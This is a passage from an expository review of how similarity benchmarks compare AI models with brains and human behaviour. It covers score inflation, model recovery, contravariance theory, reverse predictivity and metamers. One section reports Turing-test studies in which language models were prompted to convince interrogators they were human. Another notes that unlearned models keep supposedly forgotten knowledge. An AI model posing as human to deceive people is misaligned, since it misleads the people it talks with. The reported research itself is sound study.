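The test also compares overall distributions instead of individual questions. An unlearned model could retain facts about one author and do unusually badly on questions about another, yet still match the reference's distribution. Building a true reference for facts that a large model learned during its original training would require repeating that training without those facts, which is usually far too expensive.

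Even a close match in outputs doesn't show that the information has been removed from the weights. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) used another unlearning benchmark to test methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The models retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge on average. Compressing the weights to 4 bits each raised the figure to 83%. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding them undid much of the change.

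## Raising the score without a closer match

An unlearned model can match the reference's answers while its weights still contain the facts it was meant to forget, because the benchmark compares only answers. Every similarity score depends on some properties of the reference and ignores the rest, so changing a model to raise its score improves the match on the measured properties but may leave the others unchanged. For instance, CKA barely falls when a model lacks a small component of the reference's activity.

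A score can rise without a closer match even when nobody intends to cheat. A researcher who reports the best of 50 layers, or keeps whichever training method gives the highest brain score, is selecting for anything that raises the score, whether or not it brings the match closer. One way to tell whether the match has improved is to check whether the gain also appears on data or measures that nobody optimized for.

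### Turning random numbers into a high score

Cloos and colleagues tested how high a score can go while the match remains poor. They start with a table Y of random numbers, the same size as a table X of monkey recordings, and calculate how a tiny change to each number would affect the similarity score. They then change all the numbers slightly in the direction that raises the score:

Y ← Y + η ∂score(X, Y)/∂Y

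where η is a small step size. They repeat this until the score is close to its maximum of 1, using a refined version of the rule. Training a neural network works in much the same way, except that here the procedure adjusts the activity directly and there is no network.

As the score rises, they check whether the artificial activity contains the same information about the monkey's task as the real recordings. A decoder, which is a simple classifier, tries to read a task variable from the activity, and they measure its accuracy on held-out data. They used five sets of recordings:

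| Brain area | Recorded neurons | Variable to decode |
|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal cortex | 727 | Whether the monkey is judging color or motion |
| Frontal eye field | 1,220 | Whether the monkey is judging color or motion |
| Primary motor cortex | 141 | Which of eight directions the monkey is reaching in |
| IT | 168 | Which of eight object categories is in the image |
| V1 and V2 | 205 | Whether the image shows a texture or noise |

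For the frontal eye field, the artificial data reached a CKA near 1 while the decoder did worse than it did on the real recordings. The same happened when the score came from linear regression with no penalty and no held-out data. A high score is especially easy to get with that version because the frontal eye field table, after some compression, has 462 rows and 278 columns. A regression on random numbers would therefore explain about 278/462, or 60%, of the variance.

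Even with a ridge penalty and held-out data, artificial data that scored near 1 still lacked some of the task information at some penalty strengths. This matters more for brain benchmarks, which generally use a constrained map and held-out data.

Cloos and colleagues also looked for a threshold that would mark a good score. For each measure and dataset, they recorded the similarity score at which the decoder's accuracy had risen 90% of the way from chance to its accuracy on the real recordings. For the prefrontal recordings, this score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. For Procrustes similarity, it was about 0.5 on the prefrontal recordings but above 0.8 on the frontal eye field recordings, although the monkeys were doing similar tasks. A Procrustes score of 0.7 could therefore be good for the prefrontal recordings but poor for the frontal eye field.

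Much of this variation comes from how each dataset's variance is spread over its components. The largest component appeared in the artificial data first, and the smaller ones appeared later. When Cloos and colleagues replaced the recordings with random data with the same variances, each component appeared at nearly the same score as before.

They then optimized two measures at once. They picked a target for each and adjusted the random numbers to minimize

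|score_A − target_A| + |score_B − target_B|

Repeating this for many pairs of targets showed which combinations are possible. For the frontal eye field recordings, a high Procrustes similarity guaranteed a high CKA, but not the reverse. A high Procrustes similarity also guaranteed a high score on regression without a penalty or held-out data, but the score on regression with a penalty and held-out data could vary independently of it. Two common versions of RSA were mostly independent of CKA, even though another version is mathematically equivalent to CKA.

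These experiments show what can be true of a system with a high score, but not what is usually true of real models. The artificial data did not come from a system that had to perform the task. A network that has learned to switch between judging color and motion must carry information about which one to judge, whatever its CKA with the monkey's brain. The set of possible combinations is also approximate, because the optimization may have missed some.

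### Choosing a layer or measure after seeing the results

Choosing the best-scoring layer can raise a model's score without any change to the model. Suppose every layer of a network has a true score of 0.30, and limited data adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each measured score. The best of 10 layers will score about 0.33 on average, and the best of 100 about 0.35.

Reporting the best layer's score is still common. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) scores each model by its highest-scoring layer, on the grounds that different layers capture different levels of abstraction. That is a good reason to examine every layer, but the highest score is still partly due to chance.

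The effect can be large when scores are low. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared image networks with human fMRI recordings using RSA. An untrained network scored 0.053 when its first layer was assigned in advance to V1, the first stage of the visual cortex. Choosing the best-scoring layer instead raised this to 0.102, while the conventionally trained network stayed at 0.022. The untrained network's best-scoring layer was a fully connected one that compresses the whole image into 512 numbers, which makes it an odd candidate for a model of V1.

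*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) chooses the layer on separate images, which removes the part of the gain that comes from luck. Doing so might not have removed the untrained network's gain, because an unsuitable layer may also correlate with V1 on new images.

Another remedy is to repeat the search on shuffled data, as Gröger et al. do. You et al. apply the same shuffle to every layer of a model. This matters because neighboring layers resemble each other, so searching 100 layers gives far fewer than 100 independent chances of a high score. Shuffling each layer separately would treat the layers as independent and overcorrect.

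Choosing a measure after seeing the results is harder for readers to detect. Cloos and colleagues have collected about 100 similarity measures from 14 software packages, including at least 12 versions of CKA. Measures can rank the same networks differently, so a researcher who tries enough of them may find one that favors a preferred model. If a paper reports only "CKA", readers can't tell which version produced the score.

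### Training toward a similarity benchmark

Developers can also change the model itself in ways they expect to raise the score. *Joint Rotational Invariance and Adversarial Training of a Dual-Stream Transformer* (Berrios and Deza, 2022) describes an entry that came second in that year's Brain-Score competition. Berrios and Deza started with CrossViT, a vision transformer that processes each image at two resolutions, partly because earlier work had linked multi-resolution processing to high brain scores. They then trained it on rotated images and on adversarial images, which contain small changes calculated to fool the network.

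| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average Brain-Score | V1 | V4 | IT | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | none | 0.053 | 0.158 | 0.048 | 0.035 | 0.020 |
| AlexNet | 63.3% | 0.424 | 0.508 | 0.443 | 0.447 | 0.370 |
| CrossViT, original | 83.1% | 0.442 | 0.473 | 0.478 | 0.484 | 0.500 |
| CrossViT, rotated images | 79.2% | 0.458 | 0.458 | 0.495 | 0.503 | 0.547 |
| CrossViT, adversarial images | 64.6% | 0.462 | 0.497 | 0.508 | 0.519 | 0.441 |
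| CrossViT, both | 73.5% | 0.488 | 0.493 | 0.514 | 0.531 | 0.562 |

Together, the two kinds of training raised the average from 0.442 to 0.488. The behavioral score and the score for each brain area all rose, and the V4 score was the highest of any model at the time. The training also cut the network's accuracy on ImageNet by almost ten percentage points.

Berrios and Deza also tested properties of the network that Brain-Score did not measure. It resisted adversarial attacks stronger than those in its training. When they altered images to make the network classify them as a different object, the alterations also began to look like that object to a person. The network could still separate pictures of primates and insects after a distortion that made the original network mix them up.

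These results suggest that the training changed more than the Brain-Score results, but they are weak evidence of a closer match to the brain. Adversarial training is meant to make models resist attacks, and the other two findings rest on inspecting examples. Comparing the model with new brain recordings would be a more direct test. Berrios and Deza describe a high score as necessary but not sufficient for biological plausibility.

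In *Network of Theseus (Like the ship)*, Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues (2025) directly optimized similarity to another network. They replaced the layers of a "guide" network one at a time with layers of a different design, and trained the replacements to minimize 1 − CKA between their activations and the guide's. After replacing every layer, they trained the new network on its task as usual.

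One experiment used ResNet-18 as the guide. ResNet-18 is an image classifier whose layers detect the same local patterns all over an image. The replacements were fully connected layers, which have no such built-in structure. The converted network reached 62.1% accuracy on ImageNet. Without the CKA stage, a network of the same design reached only 40.0% after an equal number of training steps. Converting GPT-2 into a recurrent network also worked much better with the CKA stage than without it.

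Here the gain in CKA did carry over to accuracy, which the CKA stage did not optimize, since it used no correct labels. Among partly trained versions of the converted ResNet, those with higher CKA later reached higher accuracy.

However, using an untrained ResNet-18 as the guide worked almost as well, giving 60.9% accuracy. That network had learned nothing about objects, so matching it could not have transferred any such knowledge. The benefit seems to come largely from how the guide's design organizes images before any learning. A high CKA with a capable network is therefore not enough to show that a model has acquired what that network learned.

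Subramaniam and colleagues repeated the procedure with a nearest-neighbor measure instead of CKA and got similar accuracy. But they trained separate networks for each measure, so the results don't show whether a network optimized for CKA would also share its guide's nearest neighbors.

### How a persona prompt changes the Turing test

A prompt can greatly change a model's score on the Turing test without changing its weights. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), interrogators exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, took turns as interrogator and human witness.

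Some models received a short prompt with instructions to convince the interrogator they were human and background such as recent news. Others also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. A system's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator chose it as the human.

| AI system | Undergraduates | Online participants | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
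| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5, without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4o, without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 23% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Without it, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen chose the persona and the two models to give it to after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study. They then tested their choice on new participants, so luck in that selection can't explain the high win rates.

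In a replication with 15-minute conversations, GPT-5 won 59% of its games with the same persona, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. Success with the persona thus extended to a newer model and longer conversations, but the replication had no condition without the persona, so it can't show how much the persona helped.

Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a persona does not invalidate the result, because every AI system needs some kind of instruction and developers could train the same behavior into a model. This is a good defense of the claim that these systems can pass. But a win rate describes a model together with its prompt, so it is a poor way to rank models whose developers put different effort into prompting. Without a persona, GPT-4o scored 21% and GPT-4.5 scored 36%. Those scores are comparable with each other, but not with the 73% that GPT-4.5 scored with a persona. In an earlier version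 of the test, with one conversation at a time, interrogators judged GPT-4o to be human 77% of the time when it had a persona.

A win rate of 73% is also strange for a test of similarity. If GPT-4.5 had been indistinguishable from people, interrogators would have chosen it as the human about half the time. Instead, they could often tell the two apart but labelled them the wrong way round. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human. They add that people also differ in how human they seem, and that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played the introverted, slang-using character.

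The interrogators' methods support this reading. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When explaining their verdicts, they most often cited the style of a witness's language. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but are less able to work out for themselves what that requires.

In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the persona's effect carries over to other judges. They gave 557 pairs of conversations from the study to language models and to GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text. The persona cut accuracy from 69% to 40% for the original human interrogators, from 96% to 59% for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 93% to 58% for GPT-5.5. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed, and was 89% over all the conversations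 when given only the witnesses' messages.

The persona therefore made the models seem more human to people and language models, but it did not remove the statistical patterns that GPTZero detects. GPTZero is not a general measure of similarity to people. It identified ELIZA in only 59% of pairs, while the two language models identified it every time. GPTZero detects patterns typical of modern language models, and ELIZA's simple rules produce different ones.

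Other work finds that human and automated judges disagree. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,191 tests covering conversation, image captions, word associations and three visual tasks. An earlier version of the study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022), found that people had some difficulty telling AI answers from human ones, but simple machine-learning classifiers did far better.

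Giving a model a personality does not always work either. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people in group chats distinguished humans from AI with 72% accuracy, although every model had a personality prompt. The models' messages were on average more than three times as long as people's, which may have helped people identify them.

### Defenses against inflated scores

Brain-Score already uses hidden test recordings. These are less effective against repeated submissions than against direct fitting, because a team can submit many versions and keep the one with the highest score. Data collected after the developers have finalized the model would solve this problem. Neither kind of data can correct a fault in the measure, such as CKA's insensitivity to small components.

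Fixing in advance which layer corresponds to which brain area removes the search for the best layer and makes it harder for an implausible match to get a high score. Berrios and Deza used the same CrossViT layer for V1, V2 and V4, so the network's good scores for those areas don't show that it processes images in the same succession of stages as the brain. A rule that assigned a later layer to each successive area would have tested this. But the assignment may be wrong, and a good model could then get a low score. Researchers can reduce this risk by also reporting the best layer, chosen on separate images.

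Using several measures helps only if they detect different faults. The joint optimization suggests that when a model already has a high Procrustes score, adding CKA provides little protection, whereas adding regression with a penalty and held-out data could provide more. Requiring an adequate score on each measure is also a stricter test than averaging the scores, because a large gain on one measure can hide a failure on another in the average.

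Simple baselines show how much of a score needs explaining. In the 2022 competition, raw pixels scored 0.158 on V1, almost a third of the CrossViT entry's 0.493. AlexNet, a much older network, scored higher than the CrossViT entry on V1 and reached 87% of the entry's overall average. Similar baselines for other benchmarks include sentence length for language recordings and a uniform guess for surveys.

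Cloos and colleagues use two baselines made from the recordings. The first averages the activity over all trials and conditions, which preserves only each neuron's changes over time and removes all information about the task. A score that doesn't beat this baseline is no evidence that the model captures the task. The second splits the recorded neurons into two groups and compares them with each other. A model that reaches this score is as similar to the recorded neurons as other neurons from the same dataset are.

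Comparing a model's score with the agreement between animals can change how the score is interpreted. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) found that, relative to this agreement, two image networks matched monkeys' V1 and IT about equally well. The networks had a higher CKA with V1 than with IT, which on its own would suggest that they are better models of V1, but the CKA between animals was also higher for V1, by a similar factor.

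Before interpreting a model's score, researchers can also set a baseline by optimizing random data toward the same recordings and finding the score at which a decoder recovers the task variable. If the model scores below that point, or if the decoder never recovers the variable from the random data, the score alone is poor evidence that the model contains the variable. Researchers still have to decide which variables matter, and a missing variable will go unnoticed if nobody tests for it.

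## Whether a high score picks out the right computation

A score that nobody has inflated can still fail to single out the right model. Centaur predicted people's choices well even without the task instructions, so its score alone couldn't show whether it was following the task or extrapolating from earlier choices. Nobody can check which model is right for real brains and people, because researchers are still trying to find out what computation they perform. Model recovery avoids this problem by using a known model to generate the reference data, then testing whether the benchmark picks that model out of a list of candidates.

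### Putting a known network in place of the brain

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested linear regression and CKA in this way. They first compared a range of networks with the monkey recordings on Brain-Score. Networks with very different designs predicted V2, V4 and IT almost equally well, with a standard deviation in scores below 0.03. Scores differed clearly only for V1, where networks with known properties of V1 built in did better. Either the designs are about equally good models of the other areas, or the score can't distinguish between them.

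To find out, they put a network in the monkey's place. There were six candidates:

- AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional networks, which detect the same local patterns all over an image.
- CORnet-S is recurrent, so some of its layers feed their output back into themselves.
- ViT-B/32 is a transformer, whose attention layers let distant parts of an image interact directly.
- MLP-Mixer-B/16 combines image patches using fully connected layers.

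Each model served in turn as the "brain". Han and colleagues sampled 3,000 units from each layer of that model while it processed 3,200 images, then scored all six candidates against it. The candidate with the matching design had usually started from different random weights, so it was not an exact copy. The test was much easier than a real experiment because the data had no noise, the right design was always among the candidates, and the sample from each layer was far larger than the few hundred sites that monkey recordings usually cover.

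With regression, the right design scored highest for most layers, but another design scored higher for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. CORnet-S sometimes scored highest when the target was ResNet18. A neuroscientist with that result would have concluded that the "brain" has recurrent connections, although ResNet18 has none. Researchers studying real brains have argued for recurrence in the ventral stream partly because recurrent networks predict its neurons better.

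CKA ranked the right design first for every target, but some wrong designs scored almost as high. The margin grew when Han and colleagues used every unit in the target layer instead of a sample, which isn't possible with electrodes.

Texture and noise images separated the designs less well than photographs or synthetic objects did. Brain-Score uses texture and noise images for V1 and V2, so its scores for those areas may be especially poor at identifying a design. However, the texture and noise set had only 135 images, while the others had at least 3,000, which may explain part of the difference.

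Neuroscientists often want to identify a general principle, such as whether the visual system uses something like attention, rather than an exact network. Han and colleagues therefore compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers, excluding the target itself. Across three targets, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly on 15 layers with CKA and on 10 with regression. On such layers, the result can depend on which networks from each group a researcher tests.

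In the same study, AlexNet predicted responses in the monkey's visual cortex about as well as it predicted those of another AlexNet, or slightly better. The visual cortex is not an AlexNet, so a model can get the regression score of a true match without being a true match.

A real brain can serve as a similar check when researchers know something it can't do. Language models can predict how the human visual cortex responds to photographs, and some researchers have suggested that language shapes the visual cortex itself. *Monkey See, Model Knew* used language models to predict brain responses in four people and six macaques, using the same 1,000 captioned photographs for both species. The pattern of scores was markedly similar in both. Macaques have no language, so finding that a language model predicts activity in a visual area is weak evidence that the area uses language. The model can succeed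 because a caption describes what is in the picture, which any visual system needs to represent.

### Recovering a model from millions of choices

*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) reports a recovery test with realistic noise. The test used the THINGS dataset, in which people saw three photographs of objects at a time and picked the odd one out. People disagree so often on this task that the majority choice of the other participants matches a person's own choice only 67.8% of the time.

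To predict these choices, a researcher fits a square table of weights W to a network's features. If z_a is the list of features for image a, the similarity between images a and b is

S(a, b) = (W z_a) · (W z_b)

Three images form three pairs, and each pair has a strength of

e^(S/T)

where S is the pair's similarity. The probability that a is the odd one out is the strength of the pair it doesn't belong to, b and c, divided by the total strength of all three pairs. Image a is therefore the likely choice when b and c are very similar. T sets how random the choices are. A network with 1,000 features has a million weights in W.

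Avitan and Golan fitted 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human judgments and adjusted T so that each network's choices were as variable as people's. Each fitted network then generated artificial choices. The researchers refitted all 20 networks to these choices from scratch, including the one that had produced them, and checked which predicted new choices best. They ran 600 such simulations for each size of dataset.

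Guessing would pick the right network 5% of the time. The best predictor was the right network less than 20% of the time with a few thousand choices, and less than half of the time with 100,000. This rate leveled off below 80%, even with 4.2 million choices. When the researchers added ten more networks to the list, it leveled off near 70%. Identifying only the network's kind of training or architecture was not much easier. The best predictor had the same kind of training as the true network in 73.7% of cases, and the same kind of architecture in 70.3%.

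The errors were systematic. A version of CLIP often scored highest on data that other networks had produced. Limiting every network to 500 features did not help, so the problem isn't simply that some networks have more weights to adjust.

Much of the confusion comes from the flexibility of the fit. Suppose people judge similarity mainly by whether objects are alive. One network's features vary mostly with whether an object is alive and slightly with its size, while another's vary mostly with size and slightly with whether the object is alive. Without fitting, the first network predicts people's judgments better. If the fit can weight features freely, it can amplify the second network's weak signal for living things until both networks predict equally well, and the score no longer distinguishes them. In the simulations, networks were harder to recover when fitting to human data had changed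 their representations more, or when their representations had more effective dimensions after fitting.

Restricting the fit made the right network easier to recover but predictions of the human data less accurate. With the most flexible fit, several networks came close to the noise ceiling on the human data, and none was significantly better than all the others. A researcher who chose the fitting method by its predictive accuracy would therefore choose the one that is worst at telling the networks apart.

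A recovery rate approaching 80% is still far above chance, so predictive accuracy is some evidence of which model is right. But the true model was always among the candidates, whereas in a real comparison no candidate is an exact model of a person. Avitan and Golan therefore consider successful recovery necessary but not sufficient. They also caution that they can't tell from their results how severe the trade-off is for brain recordings.

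### The same function from different representations

These failures might come from flaws in particular scores, and a better score could avoid them. A more basic problem is that two systems can compute the same thing with different internal activity. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) showed this in deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyze exactly. They also showed that networks with the same representations can compute different functions.

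A small example shows both. Three networks receive two uncorrelated signals, a and b, each with a variance of 1, and pass them through two hidden units:

| Network | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Output | CKA with network 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10a | b | a + b | 1 |
| 2 | a | 10b | a + b | 0.02 |
| 3 | 10a | b | a − b | 1 |

Networks 1 and 2 give the same output for every input because their outgoing weights cancel the scaling. Their CKA is only 200/10,001, or about 0.02, because a dominates the hidden activity in one network and b dominates it in the other. Networks 1 and 3 have identical hidden activity, so their CKA is 1, but their outputs differ. Linear regression predicts each network's hidden activity perfectly from any other's, so it detects neither difference.

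Real networks may not have this much freedom. Braun and colleagues found that networks that tolerate noise in their weights must use representations specific to the task. In the example, suppose a signal passes through an incoming weight c and an outgoing weight 1/c, each with a little independent noise. The variance of the output error is proportional to c² + 1/c², which is 2 when c is 1 and about 100 when c is 10. A brain with unreliable connections would therefore have smaller errors if it avoided extreme scaling.

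Lampinen and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training produces representations dominated by simple features. A network can compute a simple feature and a complex one equally reliably, even though the simple one accounts for most of the variation in its activity. Two networks that share only the simple feature will then look alike on measures that favor large components, such as CKA. When Cloos and colleagues optimized random data for similarity to brain recordings, the same bias made the largest components appear first. Similarity scores may therefore be least informative about the complex computations that researchers most want to understand.

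### The argument that hard tasks leave few solutions

Cao and Yamins (2024) offer a reason to expect similar computations anyway, which they call the contravariance principle. The harder a task is, the fewer networks of a given size can solve it, so the more alike any two solutions must be. Many different networks could tell a black image from a white one, but far fewer could recognize thousands of kinds of objects from any angle. If a brain and a network both solve a hard enough task, their solutions should be similar.

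Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a version of this in *Contravariance Theory*. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map, plus a constant, turns the activity of one into the activity of the other, and strongly aligned if their units correspond one to one, apart from scale. In general, weak alignment does not imply strong alignment. For example, if one network's units carry signals u and v and another's carry u + v and u − v, the layers are weakly aligned but generally not strongly aligned.

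Their first theorem shows when the distinction disappears. Many networks apply ReLU to each unit, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The first network's outputs then bend where u = 0 and where v = 0, while the second network's bend where u = −v and where u = v. A linear map can combine and rescale these outputs but can't move the bends, so the two layers are no longer weakly aligned after ReLU. So if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, their units must correspond one to one, provided the task makes real use of each unit's bend.

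Some units may not meet that condition. Let d be the number of units in a layer, and m the fewest bends that any network of this kind needs in that layer to solve the task. At least m/d of the units then have a counterpart in the other network. For example, if a task requires at least 700 bends in a layer of 1,000 units, at least 70% of the units have a counterpart. Yamins and Nayebi use m to measure how hard a task is.

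A second theorem extends the match to earlier layers. If two networks are weakly aligned at the last layer, they are strongly aligned at the layer before it, and so on toward the input. This theorem also assumes that each layer is minimal, meaning roughly that it has no redundant units, and that the networks are outside an exceptional set in which different earlier layers happen to produce the same later one. Yamins and Nayebi prove that randomly chosen weights would almost never fall in this set, but training does not choose weights at random.

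The theorem also requires the last layers to match exactly. A version for approximate matches allows some error, but the bound on the error can grow with each step back through the layers. If it doubled at each of five steps, the error at the earliest layer could be up to 32 times the error at the last.

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard tasks. They leave open whether real networks and brains are minimal, and whether learning avoids the exceptional cases. They think minimality is plausible, partly because larger models keep improving, which suggests that the extra units are useful, and partly because redundant neurons would waste energy. Nobody has yet shown that a brain meets the theorems' conditions. The theorems assume weak alignment, and a network that explains half the variance in a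 brain area falls far short of that.

Yamins and Nayebi also suggest that the search for the right similarity measure is "a bit moot", because on hard tasks, networks that match by a loose measure must also match by a strict one. This doesn't apply to raw RSA or CKA. Networks 1 and 2 in the example above are strongly aligned, since their units differ only in scale, but their CKA is 0.02. Copying some units many times can distort RSA and CKA in the same way as rescaling them. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge this and propose removing such differences before comparing networks.

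Yamins and Nayebi's theory makes the testable prediction that, among models that perform a task well, regression scores should relate more closely to behavior than RSA or CKA scores do. Earlier work found the opposite, but they point out that it included many networks with random weights and poor performance, to which the theory does not apply.

### Predicting a model's units from neurons

The usual regression, which predicts brain activity from a model's features, can't detect features that the model has and the brain lacks. A network that contained every feature of a brain area plus a thousand others could still get a perfect score, because the regression can give the extra features zero weight. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, therefore also ran the regression in the other direction, using the activity of IT neurons in macaques to predict each unit of a network.

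The monkeys viewed 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, along with 300 drawings, outlines and other variations, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). The best networks explained about 50% of the variance in the neurons' responses, but many of the networks' units could not be predicted from the neurons. When Muzellec and Kar used one monkey's neurons to predict another's, the predictions worked equally well in both directions. This control matters because electrodes record only a small sample of neurons, which could have made any prediction from them poor.

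An earlier version of *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), which used 288 recording sites, found that the most predictable tenth of units was better than the least predictable tenth at predicting how well people and macaques told objects apart. Reverse prediction can therefore help researchers decide which parts of a network to treat as a model of the brain.

A low reverse score doesn't show that the neurons lack the information in a unit, however. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) gives an example that involves two layers of a network. One layer contains only a signal X, which follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The other contains X and also M(X² − 1), where M is a fixed number. A linear map predicts the first layer perfectly from the second. In the other direction, it can recover only X, so the share of variance it explains is

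R² = 1 / (1 + 2M²)

This is one third when M is 1, although each layer contains enough information to calculate the other exactly. Similarly, a linear map may fail to predict a unit because the unit depends nonlinearly on the neurons' signals. A low reverse score shows only that a linear map cannot read the unit's activity from the recorded neurons.

Changes that improve the ordinary score can worsen the reverse score. The abstract for a talk, *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, reports this effect for larger networks and for networks optimized for a single task. It also reports that training on several behaviorally meaningful objectives can improve both scores.

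Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski tried to reduce the asymmetry by changing how a network spreads its variance over its components (*Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, August 2026). When the components are ranked from largest variance to smallest, the share of variance in component i is roughly proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α concentrates the variance in the first few. They trained a ResNet-50 without labels or brain data and added a penalty for the distance between its α and a target value.

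The neurons explained 12% of the variance in the original network's units and 29% in the networks with the largest α. To combine the two directions, Kostousov and colleagues used

2FR / (F + R)

where F is the ordinary (forward) score and R is the reverse score. This combined score rose from about 20% to 31%. They describe the loss in forward prediction as modest, but these figures imply that it fell from roughly half of the variance to about a third.

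The higher reverse score may partly reflect a simpler network. Concentrating the variance left the network with fewer effective dimensions, which generally makes a network easier to predict. In the extreme case, a network that registered only the brightness of an image might be easy to predict from the brain and still be a very poor model of it. The combined score also kept rising when α went beyond 1, the approximate value in the visual cortex, so it did not simply reflect how brain-like the network's spread of variance was. The experiment covers one network design, one layer and one set of recordings.

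### Using the maps that connect one animal to another

A map that is too flexible can make different systems look alike, while one that is too strict can make two brains of the same species look different. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) propose a way to choose how strict the maps should be. Their method finds the strictest set of maps that predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible, then uses the same maps between a model and a brain, in both directions. Feather and colleagues also use agreement between animals as their standard in the NeuroAI Turing Test, but Thobani and colleagues use it to choose the maps as well.

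A good set of maps should match the same brain area across animals while keeping different areas apart. Thobani and colleagues measure this with

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average dissimilarity between an area and the same area in other animals, and b is its average dissimilarity to other areas. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, s is 0.75. Maps that are too strict raise a, and maps that are too flexible lower b.

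One study compared ways of predicting one network's responses from another's, starting with an artificial species, a set of networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Linear regression predicted responses in the same layer of another network only moderately well, because each unit's nonlinear function distorts the relationship. A

second method undid this function, applied a linear map and then applied the function again. It predicted about as well as a very flexible map, a seven-layer network fitted to a million responses, and was better at telling layers apart. A strict method that pairs up individual units did worse at both.

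In recordings from 31 mice, an approximate version of this map also beat linear regression at predicting the activity of one mouse's neurons from that of other mice. In human fMRI data, ridge regression was best at both predicting activity and distinguishing brain areas. Thobani and colleagues suggest that fMRI may be too coarse to show the effect of the nonlinear function.

They conclude that accurate prediction and identifying the right mechanism do not inherently conflict. Their results refute the claim that stricter maps are always better at identification. But they measured identification mainly by how well a map separates brain areas or layers, whereas Avitan and Golan had to find which of 20 networks had produced a set of choices. A map could separate V1 from a higher visual area and still fail to separate two good models of V1. Avitan and Golan also suggest using the differences between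 individuals to limit the fit, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

Mapping in both directions helped separate models. The researchers had trained several networks in one set to place units with similar responses near each other, as in the visual cortex. Ordinary regression from model to brain barely distinguished these networks from ones without the spatial constraint. Regression from brain to model gave clearly higher scores to networks with a moderate constraint, in agreement with earlier work that matched individual units. As with the penalty on α, this result calls for caution, because a spatial constraint could also make a network simpler and therefore easier to predict. Thobani and colleagues add that recording only a sample of neurons may affect the results of regression from brain to model.

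### Inputs that a model can't tell apart

All of these tests use images that researchers chose without regard to the model's particular weaknesses. Metamers, which are designed to expose such weaknesses, are physically different inputs that a system responds to in the same way. For example, a pure yellow light and a mixture of red and green light can look identical to people. Artificial units have metamers too. A unit that adds the brightness of two pixels responds in the same way to values of 3 and 1 as to 2 and 2.

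Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated metamers for models of vision and hearing. They adjusted an artificial input until a chosen layer of the model responded to it almost exactly as it did to a natural image or sound, then asked people to identify the result. People often found metamers from late layers unrecognizable. The models were therefore insensitive to differences that matter a great deal to people.

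Other models also tended to fail to recognize the metamers that people couldn't recognize. This suggests that some of the differences a model ignores are specific to that model and not required by the task. Changes to the models made their metamers easier for people to recognize but did not close the gap between people and models. The recognizability of a model's metamers was also largely unrelated to its scores on brain benchmarks, so this test detects a fault that those scores miss. Regression can miss it because, in natural images, the properties a model ignores may be correlated with those it uses.

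If people can't recognize a layer's metamers, the layer ignores some differences that people notice. Recognizable metamers are weaker evidence that the layer matches human perception. A layer that copied every pixel would pass the test, because its only metamer for a photograph would be the photograph itself. Researchers therefore also need to test whether the model ignores the differences that people ignore. Even two people may not have exactly the same metamers, and Thobani and colleagues give this as a reason why one brain may never predict another perfectly.

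Researchers can also design images to test a model's predictions about particular neurons. In *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) exaggerate the features in an image that a model associates with an IT neuron's response. These images revealed differences between models that ordinary scores had hidden in how well they match the brain. If a model predicts responses to ordinary photographs using a feature that only accompanies the one the neuron responds to, it should do badly on such images.

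### Examining and changing the parts

A model can also predict accurately through steps unlike the brain's. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) examined a leading model of the mouse visual system that other researchers had trained on recordings from many mice. They presented moving patterns to the model and analyzed its units stage by stage, much as a physiologist would study neurons.

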